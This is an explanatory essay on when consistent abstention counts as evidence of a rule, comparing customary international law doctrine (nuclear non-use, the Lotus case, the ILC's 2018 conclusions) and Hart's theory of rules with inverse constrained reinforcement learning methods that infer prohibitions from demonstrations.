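# When consistent abstention is evidence of a rule: legal theory and machine inference of prohibitions

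## Why an agent might never do something

An agent, whether a person, a government or a machine, consistently abstains from an act if it never does it despite being able to. International lawyers treat such a record, under certain conditions, as evidence of unwritten law, and computer scientists have written algorithms that draw a similar conclusion from recordings of people driving or walking. Both inferences are difficult because an agent that obeys a rule against an act may leave exactly the same record as one that has no wish to do it or never had the chance.

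### Nuclear weapons since 1945

In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and, three days later, on Nagasaki. *Nagasaki marks 81st atomic bomb anniversary* (Yamaguchi, 2026) puts the toll at 140,000 in Hiroshima and, by the end of that year, 70,000 in Nagasaki. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since, though the world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 of them at the height of the arms race in the 1980s. Many people expected the weapons to be used again. *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald's study of American non-use, quotes the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow, who said in 1960 that some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years.

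The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, had to interpret this record when the General Assembly asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Its opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), recounts that some states took fifty years of non-use as evidence that the nuclear powers felt legally bound. Other states replied that they had always reserved the right to use the weapons in self-defence, and that nobody had done so "merely because circumstances that might justify their use have fortunately not arisen". The court found the world's states "profoundly divided" and declined to infer a legal conviction from the record. It held, by eleven votes to three, that neither custom nor treaty contained a comprehensive ban.

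The disagreement continues. The European Leadership Network's *Thirty years later, the ICJ's advisory opinion on nuclear weapons still matters* reports that a treaty prohibiting the weapons has come into force while deterrence has moved back to the centre of security policy.

The judges had been looking for a rule of customary international law, which is unwritten law that binds states because they generally act in a certain way and accept that way of acting as law. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, set out how to establish such a rule in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). One must show that there is a general practice, meaning conduct that is widespread, representative and consistent, and separately that states accept the practice as law. Lawyers call this acceptance opinio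 juris, meaning that states follow the practice out of a sense of legal right or obligation. Both are required, because a practice without opinio juris is only a usage that binds nobody, however common it is, and a legal conviction that no practice supports is "mere aspiration". Prohibitions are hard to establish this way, as the Commission concedes, because obeying them leaves little to observe. The main question is then whether states accept the inaction as law.

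### The rival explanations

A rule is one explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons. Tannenwald argues that a taboo, a shared moral prohibition on using them first, developed after 1945 and is necessary to explain the pattern.

The more common explanation is prudence. A leader who expects a nuclear reply will hold back whether or not there is a rule. This fits Washington and Moscow well enough from the time when each could destroy the other, but it fits less well where the enemy had no bomb, as in America's war in Vietnam or Britain's in the Falklands. *Taboo or tradition* (2010) treats restraint towards non-nuclear states as the outstanding problem for explanations based on deterrence alone. The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* adds that after seventy years one might expect many memoirs by leaders grateful that deterrence had stopped them, but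 there are not many. The article also gives reasons to doubt the taboo. Nuclear powers still plan for nuclear use, which makes it hard to call use unthinkable, and research from 2011 found the American public's aversion to it relatively weak.

An agent may also abstain out of indifference, because it has nothing to gain from the act and so needs no rule to keep it from acting. Tannenwald discusses the political scientist John Mueller, who held that major war had been going out of use in the industrialized world since the First World War and that nuclear weapons were irrelevant to its decline. On that account, the great powers didn't use the bomb because they had lost interest in the kind of war it was for. Tannenwald answers that there were plenty of smaller wars. The claim that justifying circumstances never arose also belongs here more than under lack of opportunity, because the nuclear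 powers could have launched their weapons on any day of those fifty years. They said that no attack had been grave enough to call for it.

Most states have never used a nuclear weapon because they don't have one, so their record is no evidence of what they would do if they had one.

Ignorance can explain why a state does not act, though not in the nuclear case, since a government with a bomb knows that it has one. A state may not protest for decades against a neighbour's claim to a stretch of sea because nobody in its foreign ministry has heard of the claim. The Commission's rapporteur on custom, Wood (2015), in *Third report on identification of customary international law*, therefore refused to treat a state's silence as consent unless the state knew of the practice or should have known of it in the circumstances.

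Several of these explanations may hold at once or at different times. Fear may have restrained one president and distaste another. Tannenwald does not claim that the taboo explains everything, and she allows that luck played a part. The causes of "non-events" are also unusually hard to isolate. The decades of nuclear non-use were also decades without war between the major powers, when two states dominated the world and Europe was divided into accepted spheres of influence. We cannot rerun history with only one of those conditions changed.

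### Regularity and rule, absence and abstention

Unlike a regularity, which is a fact about what happens, a rule is a standard people can use to judge what happens. One nuclear strike would end the regularity of non-use, but a rule against use, if there is one, could survive because other states could condemn the strike as a breach. Lawyers therefore have to do more than count cases. The Commission quotes an earlier judgment of the International Court that acting in a certain way "does not of itself demonstrate anything of a juridical nature".

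An agent abstains only if it could have acted, and abstains deliberately only if it knew it was holding back. A landlocked state that has never fenced off a strip of coastal sea has not abstained, because it has no coast. Its inaction is mere non-practice, the fact that an act does not occur, whatever the reason. The Commission counts only deliberate abstention towards custom, and warns against assuming that any given inaction is deliberate. Its examples of deliberate abstention include declining to prosecute foreign officials and refraining from using force. Wood names lack of capacity and lack of direct interest as ordinary reasons for inaction. He borrows a colleague's term, "ambiguous omission", for inaction that cannot clearly be shown to reflect acceptance as law. Even deliberate abstention may not be enough to establish custom, since the Permanent Court of International Justice, in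 its *Lotus* judgment of 1927, looked for a consciousness of duty behind it.

The Commission also says that the states whose conduct makes up the practice should include those that had an opportunity to apply the supposed rule. In the nuclear case, only a handful of states had that opportunity. The Commission adds that conduct is more likely to reflect acceptance as law when it goes against a state's clear interests or places a heavy burden on it than when it imposes no burden.

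### How much a record of abstention is worth

The remark about cost has a simple arithmetical form. Suppose an agent has met n independent occasions for an act and has abstained every time. Let p be the chance, on any one occasion, that an agent with no rule and no other reason to refrain would do the act. Let v be the chance that an agent under a rule would do it anyway. The probability of n abstentions in a row is then (1 − v)^n if there is a rule and (1 − p)^n if there is not. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable the record is with a rule than without one:

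(1 − v)^n / (1 − p)^n

If nobody ever breaks a rule (v = 0) and an unrestrained agent would do the forbidden act one time in a hundred, twenty abstentions give a ratio of about 1.2. This is hardly evidence of a rule, because an agent with no rule would produce the same record about 82 times in 100. If an unrestrained agent would do the act half the time, five abstentions give a ratio of 32. Reaching that ratio with the one-in-a-hundred act would take about 345 abstentions. The length of the record therefore matters much less than how likely the act would be without a rule. Occasional disobedience weakens the evidence but does not eliminate it. If agents break the rule one time in ten, the five abstentions still give a ratio of about 19.

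The probability that a rule exists depends on both the ratio and the odds one would have given before seeing the record. Multiplying the two gives the new odds. Someone who began at odds of one to ten in favour of a rule, or about 9 percent, would move to 3.2 to one, or about 76 percent, if the ratio were 32. If the ratio were 1.2, they would move to about 11 percent.

Indifference, inability and ignorance all affect this calculation by lowering p. If an agent cannot do the act, or does not know that it can, p is zero and each occasion multiplies the ratio by one, so even a thousand occasions add no evidence of a rule. If the agent has nothing to gain, p is close to zero, and each time it abstains adds almost no evidence. The Commission's doctrine is at least compatible with this. It requires no particular duration of a practice as long as the practice is general, and it accepts that circumstances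 calling for action arise more often in some fields than in others.

In the nuclear case, then, n is far smaller than the number of days in eighty-one years. A year with no war in which anyone would have wanted the bomb adds almost nothing. Most of the evidence comes from a few occasions when leaders might really have used it. By Tannenwald's account, some top American officials talked openly, and apparently seriously, of using nuclear weapons in the Korean War and again in the 1954 crisis over Quemoy and Matsu, islands off the Chinese coast. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, eleven years passed before the superpowers faced another nuclear crisis. If Snow's certainty had been a fair estimate of the risk, the decades without nuclear use that followed would be strong evidence that something was holding leaders back. But nobody can look up p for a nuclear crisis, and the crises were hardly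 independent, since they involved many of the same governments and war plans. A run of them is therefore weaker evidence than the formula would indicate if one simply counted them.

### Demonstrations, rewards and constraints

Machine learning researchers can write down something like p when they try to infer unstated prohibitions from demonstrations, which are recorded runs of an agent doing a task. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) begins with a model of the task, made up of states (the situations the agent can be in) and actions (the moves open to it in each state). A reward is a number for how good an action or outcome is for the task. For example, a quicker arrival might get a higher number. A constraint is a state, action or feature of the surroundings that the agent must avoid whatever the reward.

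Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car. A generic model of driving might allow speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 metres per second squared. In recordings of one car on one road, the car never exceeds 100 km/h, because of the speed limit, and never accelerates at more than 4 metres per second squared, because its engine cannot. They count both limits as constraints, because their definition covers what is infeasible as well as what is prohibited. This does no harm if an engineer wants a machine to copy the driver, but for someone who wants to know the law of the road, it merges a rule with a lack of capacity, which Wood carefully separates.

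*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the usual procedure with a small grid on which an agent seeks the shortest path to a goal. The learning program computes the direct route, marks the part of it that the expert avoided as off limits, and computes a new route. It repeats this until its route matches the expert's. This follows the reasoning of the likelihood ratio, because an expert seeking the shortest path is more likely to avoid a short cut if it is prohibited than if it is allowed. Scobee and Sastry make the link explicit. They treat every candidate constraint as equally likely at the outset, so Bayes' rule lets them rank the candidates by how likely each makes the demonstrations.

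For lawyers and programmers alike, the weak point is the choice of what to compare the rule with. The ratio compares a rule with having no reason to refrain, but an agent that loathes the act has a reason too. If such an agent would do it with a chance d on each occasion, the probability of the clean record is (1 − d)^n. If d is as small as v, the record favours neither the rule nor the loathing, however long it runs. The ratio of 32 from the five abstentions would support "this driver hates speed" just as well as "the law forbids speeding". Liu and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, which is that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Researchers commonly get round it by assuming that they already know the reward, and therefore what the agent likes and dislikes.

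An observer can't make that assumption about a head of government, but can look for cases where the rival explanations imply different behaviour. Tannenwald tries to do this with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A small nuclear bomb on its troops in the desert would have been militarily useful and, in Tannenwald's judgement, would not have killed many civilians. If only fear of nuclear retaliation held American leaders back, they should have been more likely to use nuclear weapons there than in any confrontation with Moscow. A taboo would have kept that likelihood low, but so would strong personal revulsion among those leaders.

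## The view that abstention counts only when it comes from a sense of duty

International lawyers standardly distinguish a rule from revulsion, prudence or lack of interest by asking why states abstained. On this view, consistent abstention supports a customary rule only if the states believed the law required it, and the record of abstention alone cannot prove that they did. The classic statement of this view comes from the Lotus case, which arose from a collision at sea that sank a ship.

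### The *Lotus*

On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* and the Turkish coal ship *Boz-Kourt* collided on the high seas near Lesbos. The *Boz-Kourt* sank, and eight Turks on board died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and the captain of the *Boz-Kourt* for manslaughter. A Turkish court convicted both men and sentenced Demons to eighty days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds. France protested, and the two governments agreed to ask the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, whether Turkey had been entitled to prosecute Demons.

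In *The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927), France argued before the Permanent Court of International Justice that only the country whose flag a ship flies may try its crew for what they do on board on the high seas. It said states had "rarely departed" from that principle. Its lawyer also pointed out that criminal courts outside the flag state had seldom dealt with collisions, and he inferred that states had tacitly agreed to leave such cases alone.

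The court rejected the inference and ruled for Turkey. It held that even if the scarcity of reported cases proved the facts France alleged, this would show only that states had often abstained from prosecuting, and not that they "recognized themselves as being obliged to do so". Their abstention could be called a custom only if they had abstained because they were conscious of a duty to abstain.

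The French argument had another weakness. A case like this could arise only if ships of different countries collided fatally on the high seas and a suspect then came within reach of the other country's police, as Demons did by sailing on to Constantinople. If that seldom happened, there were few abstentions to explain.

Altamira, one of the dissenting judges, doubted that inaction could ever create a custom, because he thought a custom must be positive in character and so could not consist of a total absence of precedents. Skubiszewski (1971), in *Elements of Custom and the Hague Court*, disagrees. He writes that inaction rarely creates a custom by itself, but can do so when the rule is a duty not to use some power, and that the *Lotus* judgment implies this. He also separates the court's statement about custom from its ruling on collisions, which the law of the sea has since abandoned. The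 1958 Geneva Convention on the High Seas took a position much closer to France's.

### *Nottebohm*, *North Sea* and *Nicaragua*

The International Court has not always been so strict about proof of a sense of duty. Friedrich Nottebohm, a German who had lived in Guatemala for decades, became a citizen of Liechtenstein in 1939. Guatemala treated him as an enemy during the war and took his property, and Liechtenstein sued on his behalf. In 1955 the court refused to hear the claim because his ties to Liechtenstein were too thin. It relied partly on the fact that some states decline to protect naturalised citizens who have cut their links with the country by a long absence. It took this restraint as showing that those states believed the law requires nationality to reflect real ties before one state can invoke it against another.

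But a foreign ministry might turn such a citizen away to save money or to avoid a quarrel. The *Lotus* test would have required evidence that it refused because of the law. In the court's defence, a government that receives a request for protection has to decide how to respond, so its refusals are at least deliberate. The court also relied on other evidence for the rule.

In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969 the court returned to the stricter standard. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with Germany by equidistance, which puts every point on the boundary equally far from the two coasts. They cited many boundaries that other states had drawn this way. The court observed that more than half of those states were, or soon became, parties to a treaty that provided for the method, so they were presumably applying the treaty. It conceded that no other method was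 as convenient and certain, but held that this did not make equidistance obligatory. Even many more examples would not have been enough, it said, without evidence that the states felt bound. The judges expressly followed *Lotus*, and so extended to states' actions a test that their predecessors had devised for abstentions.

*Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) applied the test to abstention again. Nicaragua accused the United States of using force against it, and the court had to decide whether customary law forbids states to use force against one another. In paragraph 188, it said it had to be satisfied that there was an opinio juris "as to the binding character of such abstention". It inferred this belief, with some caution, from states' attitudes towards UN General Assembly resolutions condemning the use of force, rather than from how long states had been at peace.

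One of the dissenters, Judge Jennings, pointed out that almost every state belongs to the United Nations, whose Charter already forbids the use of force. Their restraint, and any sense of duty behind it, may therefore come from the Charter rather than from custom. Wood (2014), in *Second report on identification of customary international law*, cites the lawyer Richard Baxter's paradox that the more states join a treaty, the fewer remain outside it whose behaviour could show that the same rule exists as custom. To count as evidence of a customary rule, abstention must therefore come from a sense of duty under customary law in particular.

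### The Commission's conclusions of 2018

The International Law Commission drew on these judgments for its 2018 conclusions. The requirement that abstention be deliberate is in conclusion 6, and the one about opportunity is in conclusion 8. The Commission also considers it indispensable to look at the states most involved in the activity, such as coastal and flag states for a rule about navigation. For the rule that France wanted in *Lotus*, these would be countries with merchant fleets and busy ports.

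In Conclusion 9, the Commission distinguishes a sense of legal obligation from comity (courtesy between states), political expediency and convenience. For example, governments regularly roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but none of them thinks the law requires it. The Commission rules out a customary rule where the practice is motivated "solely" by comity, expediency or convenience, so a government that abstains partly from prudence and partly from duty can still contribute to a customary rule.

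According to the Commission, the best evidence of a sense of duty is a state's public statement that customary law requires or forbids the conduct. Official publications, government lawyers' opinions, diplomatic letters and national court judgments can also serve as evidence. Statements can count against a rule too. If a state abstains from something while insisting that no rule forbids it, as the nuclear powers did, its abstention may have no legal effect.

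Requiring a sense of duty has a good practical justification, because it lets states hold back without binding themselves. In a 2012 case between Germany and Italy, the International Court of Justice noted that states sometimes grant foreign governments more immunity from lawsuits than the law requires, and held that this is not evidence of what the law is. If every consistent courtesy became a duty, a cautious government would have a reason to withhold courtesies occasionally to keep its options open.

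### Abstaining and keeping silent

A state may refrain from an act itself, or it may say nothing when other states do the act. Wood treats these as different kinds of inaction, and they usually support opposite conclusions. If a state never prosecutes foreign sailors, this is at best evidence that it thinks it isn't allowed to, while its silence when other states prosecute its own sailors is at best evidence that it thinks they are allowed to.

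The judges in *Lotus* considered both kinds of inaction, the failure to prosecute and the failure to protest. France relied on the scarcity of prosecutions, but the court knew of a few. Italy had prosecuted after a collision between the *Ortigia* and the *Oncle-Joseph*, and Belgium after one between the *Ekbatana* and the *West-Hinder*. France and Germany, whose ships were involved, had not protested. The court thought it unlikely that they would have stayed silent if they had believed that Italy and Belgium were breaking international law. France's own silence was therefore evidence against the tacit agreement it was trying to prove.

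States may also stay silent for reasons other than acceptance, and conclusion 10 of the International Law Commission is meant to exclude those cases. It allows a failure to react to count as acceptance only if the circumstances called for a reaction, usually because the practice harmed the silent state's interests or rights. The state must also have had actual or presumed knowledge of the practice, as Wood had required, and enough time and ability to respond.

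Britain met these conditions in the *Fisheries* case of 1951. It had not contested the way Norway drew the limits of its coastal waters for more than sixty years, and the International Court counted this against Britain's case. A landlocked state's silence would not have shown acceptance, because Norway's claim took nothing from it. One scholar Wood quotes writes that states have no duty to protest permanently against everything they dislike. Another suggests an exception for matters that affect all mankind, where silence might mean more because every state has an interest. If so, it is easier to infer acceptance from silence about the pollution of the oceans than from silence about a fishing limit.

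### Why the two elements need separate evidence

The 2018 conclusions require separate inquiries into practice and opinio juris, each with its own evidence. Wood calls it "double counting" to prove both with the same facts. Suppose that twenty governments have never prosecuted a visiting minister. An advocate may offer this as a general practice of not prosecuting. If she then offers the same facts as proof that the governments felt bound, she has in effect dropped the second requirement, because any practice would then satisfy it.

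If five abstentions favour a rule by 32 to one, as in the earlier example, counting them again as evidence of belief would wrongly raise the likelihood ratio to 1,024 to one without any new information. Separate evidence can also help where more abstentions cannot, as when the rival explanation is distaste. For example, a government that accepts a duty might be ten times as likely as one that merely dislikes the act to publish an opinion by its lawyers that the act is illegal.

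In the *Right of Passage* case of 1960, the International Court reached opposite conclusions about two similar practices because the evidence showed that one of them required permission. Portugal held enclaves inside India, and people travelling between them and the Portuguese port of Daman had to cross Indian territory. Civilians and goods had crossed freely for more than a century and a quarter, and the court found that both sides accepted this as law. Portuguese soldiers and armed police had also crossed, but they needed permission. Portugal replied that permission had always been given, so on its account the authorities had abstained from stopping either group. The court said that this made no difference, since nothing showed that Britain, or later India, had been obliged to give permission.

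Behaviour and belief are harder to separate in practice. The Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi, whom Wood quotes, calls the doctrine circular because lawyers use behaviour to find out what states believe and then use the belief to decide which behaviour matters. The International Law Commission partly answers this objection by letting lawyers use the same material as evidence of both, as long as they actually examine it for each. If a national court dismisses a prosecution because the defendant has immunity under international law, the dismissal is an abstention and the court's written reasons are evidence of belief. If a prosecutor never opens a case, the suspect also goes free, but the prosecutor gives no reasons that could serve as evidence of belief.

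### Officials whom nobody prosecutes

This difference matters for the immunity of foreign officials. In April 2000 a Belgian judge issued an arrest warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, on charges of war crimes and crimes against humanity. Congo took Belgium to the International Court. In its *Arrest Warrant* judgment of 2002, the court held that a serving foreign minister is immune from prosecution in other countries, and that it could find no exception for such crimes in national laws and court decisions.

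Judge Van den Wyngaert, whom Belgium had appointed for the case, dissented. In a passage that Wood quotes, she wrote that a "negative practice" of not prosecuting cannot in itself be evidence of opinio juris. States might abstain out of courtesy, for political or practical reasons, or because their courts had no jurisdiction over crimes committed abroad. In her view, only abstention that rested on a conscious decision could generate custom.

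This seems right as a point about evidence. Few countries would have prosecuted a foreign minister even if no immunity existed, because they would have needed a law that covered crimes abroad, a suspect within reach and a willingness to seriously damage relations with his government. Prosecution was so unlikely on any given occasion that its absence proves very little. But the majority reasoned mainly from the job of a foreign minister, who has to travel and speak for the state and could not do so under threat of arrest. Her objection weakens the argument from missing prosecutions but not this one. She also asked whether states had established the immunity, while the majority asked whether they had established an exception to it. If the missing prosecutions are evidence for neither, much depends on which side has the burden of proof, which the 2018 conclusions do not address.

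The same disagreement appears in the Commission's own work on officials' immunity, which has taken almost twenty years. In *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction*, Fife (2026) spoke for the drafting committee and recommended 17 draft articles, which the Commission adopted on 15 May. The most disputed article concerns immunity for official acts, which protects officials even after they leave office. (Yerodia's immunity, by contrast, came with his post.) An earlier draft withdrew this protection for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture and enforced disappearance. The final text adds aggression, slavery and the slave trade. The members were so divided that they took a recorded vote on the article in 2017 and voted again on 28 April 2026.

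Supporters can point to prosecutions. According to a United Nations summary record of the debate, courts have convicted foreign officials of international crimes, though mostly in Europe. That concentration makes it harder to call the practice representative. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Of Continuous Controversies and Unfinished Tasks* (2026), the lawyer Hua Deng objects that most states have taken no position, and that some may have refrained from prosecuting because they believe the immunity still applies.

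That may be true of some of them, but by the Commission's own standard Deng would have to show it, by finding governments that had a suspect within reach, considered a prosecution and dropped it because of immunity. Supporters of the new exceptions likewise cannot treat the silence of most states as consent, because a trial in Germany of, say, a former Syrian official does not call for a response from Peru. The silence of the official's own government would be stronger evidence. Some members wanted the commentary to the articles to record deliberate inaction and contrary practice, and to make clear whether the exceptions are existing law or a proposal. The commentary was still unfinished when Deng wrote in July 2026.

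### Believing in a duty that does not exist yet

The oldest objection to the duty test is that it seems to imply that either every custom begins with an error or no custom can begin. Suppose that no rule yet forbids the prosecution of foreign sailors. According to *Lotus*, such a rule can arise only if states abstain because they are conscious of a duty. But there is no duty yet, so any state that thinks there is one is mistaken. Hans Kelsen, among others, discussed this puzzle.

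One could accept the error, and Wood allows that a mistaken belief that a rule exists may come first, with practice then developing around it. This is not contradictory, but it would be odd if international law could develop only where governments were wrong about the existing law.

Skubiszewski has a better answer. In his view, states that follow a pattern of conduct eventually begin to treat it as binding. Because there is no legislature above them, they are making it law rather than reporting a rule that somebody else has made. He adds that custom sometimes replaces older law, and the law cannot already have required the conduct that brought about the change. Wood reaches a similar position from the wording of the court's statute, which refers to a practice "accepted as law". A government can accept a practice as law from now on without believing that it was already law.

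This removes the contradiction, but it also changes the test. The judges in *Lotus* asked whether states were conscious of having a duty, whereas Skubiszewski asks whether they were prepared to treat abstention as a duty. His account also limits how far back the evidence goes. If a group of states began to abstain from something in 1950 because it was expensive, and accepted a duty to abstain only in 1980, their abstention in the first thirty years shows that they had a habit, but not that they felt bound.

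### What it means for a state to believe something

The American lawyer Anthony D'Amato called it an "anthropomorphic fallacy" to look for a state's beliefs, because a state has no mind. Bin Cheng replied that lawyers readily accept that states act and break the law through their officials. A state that can act through people can also hold a view through them. Courts also attribute intentions to companies and parliaments based on what they have said and done. Wood sets out both positions and remarks that the theoretical difficulties have rarely stopped anyone from applying the concept.

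One must still decide whose view counts when officials disagree. The International Law Commission gives the example of Greece, whose supreme court once held that a foreign state has no immunity for certain acts of its armed forces. Another high court disagreed, the government refused to enforce the judgment, and the supreme court later took the opposite position. The International Court considered all of this together and concluded that Greek practice supported immunity. It was looking for the Greek state's position, so it did not need to know what any particular judge or minister thought.

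Opinio juris is therefore closer to a public commitment than to a motive. This makes it possible to prove, but the evidence for it can fail to show why a state actually abstained. A government that abstains out of fear but says it is respecting the law supplies excellent evidence of opinio juris, while one that feels bound but never says so supplies almost none. Lawyers can tolerate this because states that publicly accept a rule may properly be held to it whatever their private reasons, but it is less satisfactory for anyone trying to explain the abstention.

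### Presuming the belief, or trading it for practice

Some lawyers think the duty test is too strict. In 1958 Hersch Lauterpacht, then a judge of the International Court, proposed that courts treat all uniform conduct by governments as evidence of opinio juris unless someone shows that the governments had no such intention. He extended this to abstention "in appropriate cases". He feared that judges would otherwise deprive the conduct of states of much of its legal significance. Judge Sørensen quoted him with approval in his *North Sea* dissent.

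Two other dissenters in that case held similar views. Skubiszewski quotes Judge Tanaka, who thought it impossible to discover the motive behind each instance of practice, especially when several branches of a government take part in the decision. In his view, one could infer opinio juris only from the existence of the custom and the need that states felt for it. Judge Lachs found it "over-exacting" to require proof that every state had acted from a sense of obligation. He would have accepted general practice as provisional evidence, open to rebuttal.

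The majority in *North Sea* refused to go this far, and Wood agrees with it. He argues that many similar acts may lead states to accept a rule but do not amount to acceptance. The case against a presumption is even stronger for abstention. When a hundred governments all do the same elaborate thing, it is natural to look for a common reason, and a rule is a plausible one, but they may all fail to do something without any common reason, because governments also do nothing when they haven't thought about the matter. A presumption from abstention therefore depends heavily on Lauterpacht's qualification. It is reasonable where the states had the chance to act, knew it and gave up something they wanted, but those circumstances then provide most of the evidence and the presumption adds little.

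In 1987 Frederic Kirgis, an American international lawyer, suggested a compromise that placed the two elements, state practice and opinio juris, on a sliding scale. Very frequent and consistent practice could establish a rule with little separate proof of opinio juris, unless something showed a different intention. Where practice was sparse or inconsistent, a clear conviction that the rule existed could make up for it. He thought this explained *Nicaragua*, where the court found a ban on force even though states had often used it. The International Law Commission replies in general terms that neither states nor courts have adopted theories that play down one of the elements.

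Kirgis's view still has some merit, because independent pieces of evidence add up. Strong statements can compensate for a thin record of conduct, and conduct can compensate for a shortage of statements, but only if it is revealing. A hundred occasions on which states gave up a real advantage might reasonably replace many statements. A thousand years in which no landlocked state drew a fishing limit could not replace any, however consistent the practice, because those states had no coast and so gave up nothing.

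## The view that a rule shows in how breaches are treated

Governments sometimes publish what they think the law requires, but most groups never write down the rules they share. In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) looked for evidence of a rule that doesn't depend on official statements. He held that one must look at how people treat somebody who behaves differently from the rest.

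### Habits and social rules

Hart compares a group whose members go to the cinema on Saturday nights with one whose men take off their hats in church. Both patterns are general and can have exceptions, but the cinema-goers have only a habit. Each does what the others do, perhaps without knowing it, and nobody has cause to complain if one of them stays at home. If the churchgoers have a rule, they criticise a man who keeps his hat on, press him to remove it, and think his lapse justifies the criticism. He will usually agree. At least some of them must regard taking off one's hat as a standard for the whole group, themselves included. Hart calls this attitude the internal aspect of rules. *In Defense of the Practice Theory* gives the example of eating meat, which most Americans do, although a vegetarian breaks no rule.

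Hart requires "a critical reflective attitude", which people show when they criticise themselves and others, demand conformity and use words such as "ought" and "wrong". An observer can see and hear all of this. People need not feel bound, since someone can accept a rule without any sense of compulsion and can feel compelled where there is no rule. A group may also have a rule that a minority of its members break and reject. Hart sets no figure for how many must accept it, just as no one can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald.

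Fear of punishment is not acceptance either. In the next chapter, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart discusses a gunman who orders somebody to hand over his money. The victim was obliged to pay but had no obligation to. Conversely, a man who must report for military service still has that duty after he has bribed the police and has nothing to fear. Hart also imagines an outsider who records how a group behaves and reacts to deviations. The outsider could learn to predict the reactions well enough to avoid them, but he would treat a breach only as a sign of coming hostility, as clouds are a sign of rain. The members treat a breach as a reason to be hostile.

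### What an observer would look for

Suppose nobody in a village ever picks the apples in the churchyard. The apples may be sour, the villagers may think they are poisonous, or there may be a rule. More years of unpicked apples will not help much to show which explanation is right. An observer would learn more from how the villagers react when somebody picks one. If they merely have a habit of leaving the apples alone, they may be surprised or may not notice. If they think the apples are poisonous, they will warn the picker for his own good. If they have a rule, somebody is likely to tell him that he shouldn't have done it, and the neighbours will think the criticism fair.

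The picker's answer is also evidence. If he apologises, or says that the priest gave him permission, he is treating the rule as one that applies to him. If he tells his critic to mind her own business and the neighbours take his side, she was probably expressing a personal dislike. The observer could also listen to what parents tell their children. Hart counts reactions to threatened breaches as well as actual ones, so the observer could also watch what happens when somebody reaches for a branch.

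The International Court relied on excuses in this way in its *Nicaragua* judgment. It held that a state that breaks a supposed rule but defends itself by claiming an exception confirms the rule. This reasoning explains the court's finding more simply than Kirgis's sliding scale does.

The response to one breach can be stronger evidence about a rule than a long record of compliance. Suppose the villagers would rebuke a picker six times in ten if there were a rule, and one time in twenty if there were none. A single rebuke then favours a rule by 12 to one, whereas twenty abstentions from an unlikely act, in the earlier example, favoured one by only about 1.2 to one. If nobody rebuked the picker, that would count against a rule by about 2.4 to one.

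### Criticism without a rule

These figures depend on people rarely criticising each other where there is no rule, but people often do, for example when somebody is being foolish. Joseph Raz, a former student of Hart's, argued in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) that Hart could not distinguish a rule from a reason that everybody accepts. The philosopher G. J. Warnock had made a similar point in 1971 with an example from cricket.

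*In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* (Kaplan, 2021) gives the baseball version that later writers have used. Batters leave the field after three strikes, and fielders usually move closer when a weak player is batting. Players and fans will criticise a batter who refuses to leave and a fielder who stays back, but only the batter has broken a rule. The same can happen with an abstention. People waiting to cross a busy road keep away from the edge of the kerb, and a parent will scold a child who doesn't, but no rule forbids standing there.

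Most philosophers who have discussed the baseball example in print think that it refutes Hart. Kaplan knows of two earlier replies, both from 1999, by Matthew Kramer and Leslie Green, who argue that there is a rule for the fielders and that it seems not to be one only because we compare it with the official rules of the game. This saves Hart's theory but creates a serious problem for it, since any good advice that people press on one another could then count as a rule, including the advice about the kerb.

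Kaplan's description of Hart's attitude suggests a better reply. Kaplan writes that to accept a rule is to regard particular acts as impermissible because they depart from the pattern. The fielder's critics need not think that. They object that he is making it easier for the batter to reach base, and they would drop the objection if he had a good reason to stay back. An observer can therefore check whether people still object when the usual reason no longer applies. Nobody minds people standing on the edge of the kerb when the road is closed for a street party, but where there is a rule against crossing at a red light, some people will object to a pedestrian who does so even when there isn't a car in sight. Raz's own explanation was that a rule is a reason to set certain other reasons aside.

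He also pointed out that people have personal rules. A woman may make it a rule never to lend money to friends, whether or not anybody else does the same, and nobody will reproach her if she breaks it. Hart can fairly answer that he was describing the rules of groups, but that doesn't help an observer who wants to explain why a particular agent abstains. The woman may reproach herself after a breach, and Hart does count self-criticism, but she may do it silently.

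### Shared convictions and shared conventions

Ronald Dworkin asked why each member of a group accepts its rule. Men take off their hats in church partly because other men do, but people who think it wrong to torture prisoners do not think so because others refrain, and many would still think so if torture became common. Hart's original account treats the two groups alike, because both abstain from something and criticise those who do it.

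Hart conceded the point in his *Postscript*, published after his death in the 1994 edition of the book. He limited his theory to conventional rules, which people accept partly because the group generally follows them, and no longer offered it as an explanation of morality. He also exempted legislation, since a statute can be a legal rule before anyone has had a chance to obey or break it. A rebuke to the apple-picker is then weaker evidence of a village rule, because the villagers may each independently believe that taking the apples is theft, without sharing a convention about the churchyard.

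Dworkin objected more fundamentally that no mere fact about what people do and think can give anybody a duty. As Hart understood him, the churchgoers' practice could help to justify a rule about hats, because keeping one's hat on would then cause offence, but there would be a rule only if there were good moral grounds for it. Hart thought this far too strong, because societies have had unjustified rules that barred people of a certain colour from parks and beaches. Members do not even have to believe that their rules are morally sound, because some people follow rules out of respect for tradition or a wish to belong. Hart is surely right on the narrower question of what explains an abstention, since those rules kept people off the beaches whether or not they were justified.

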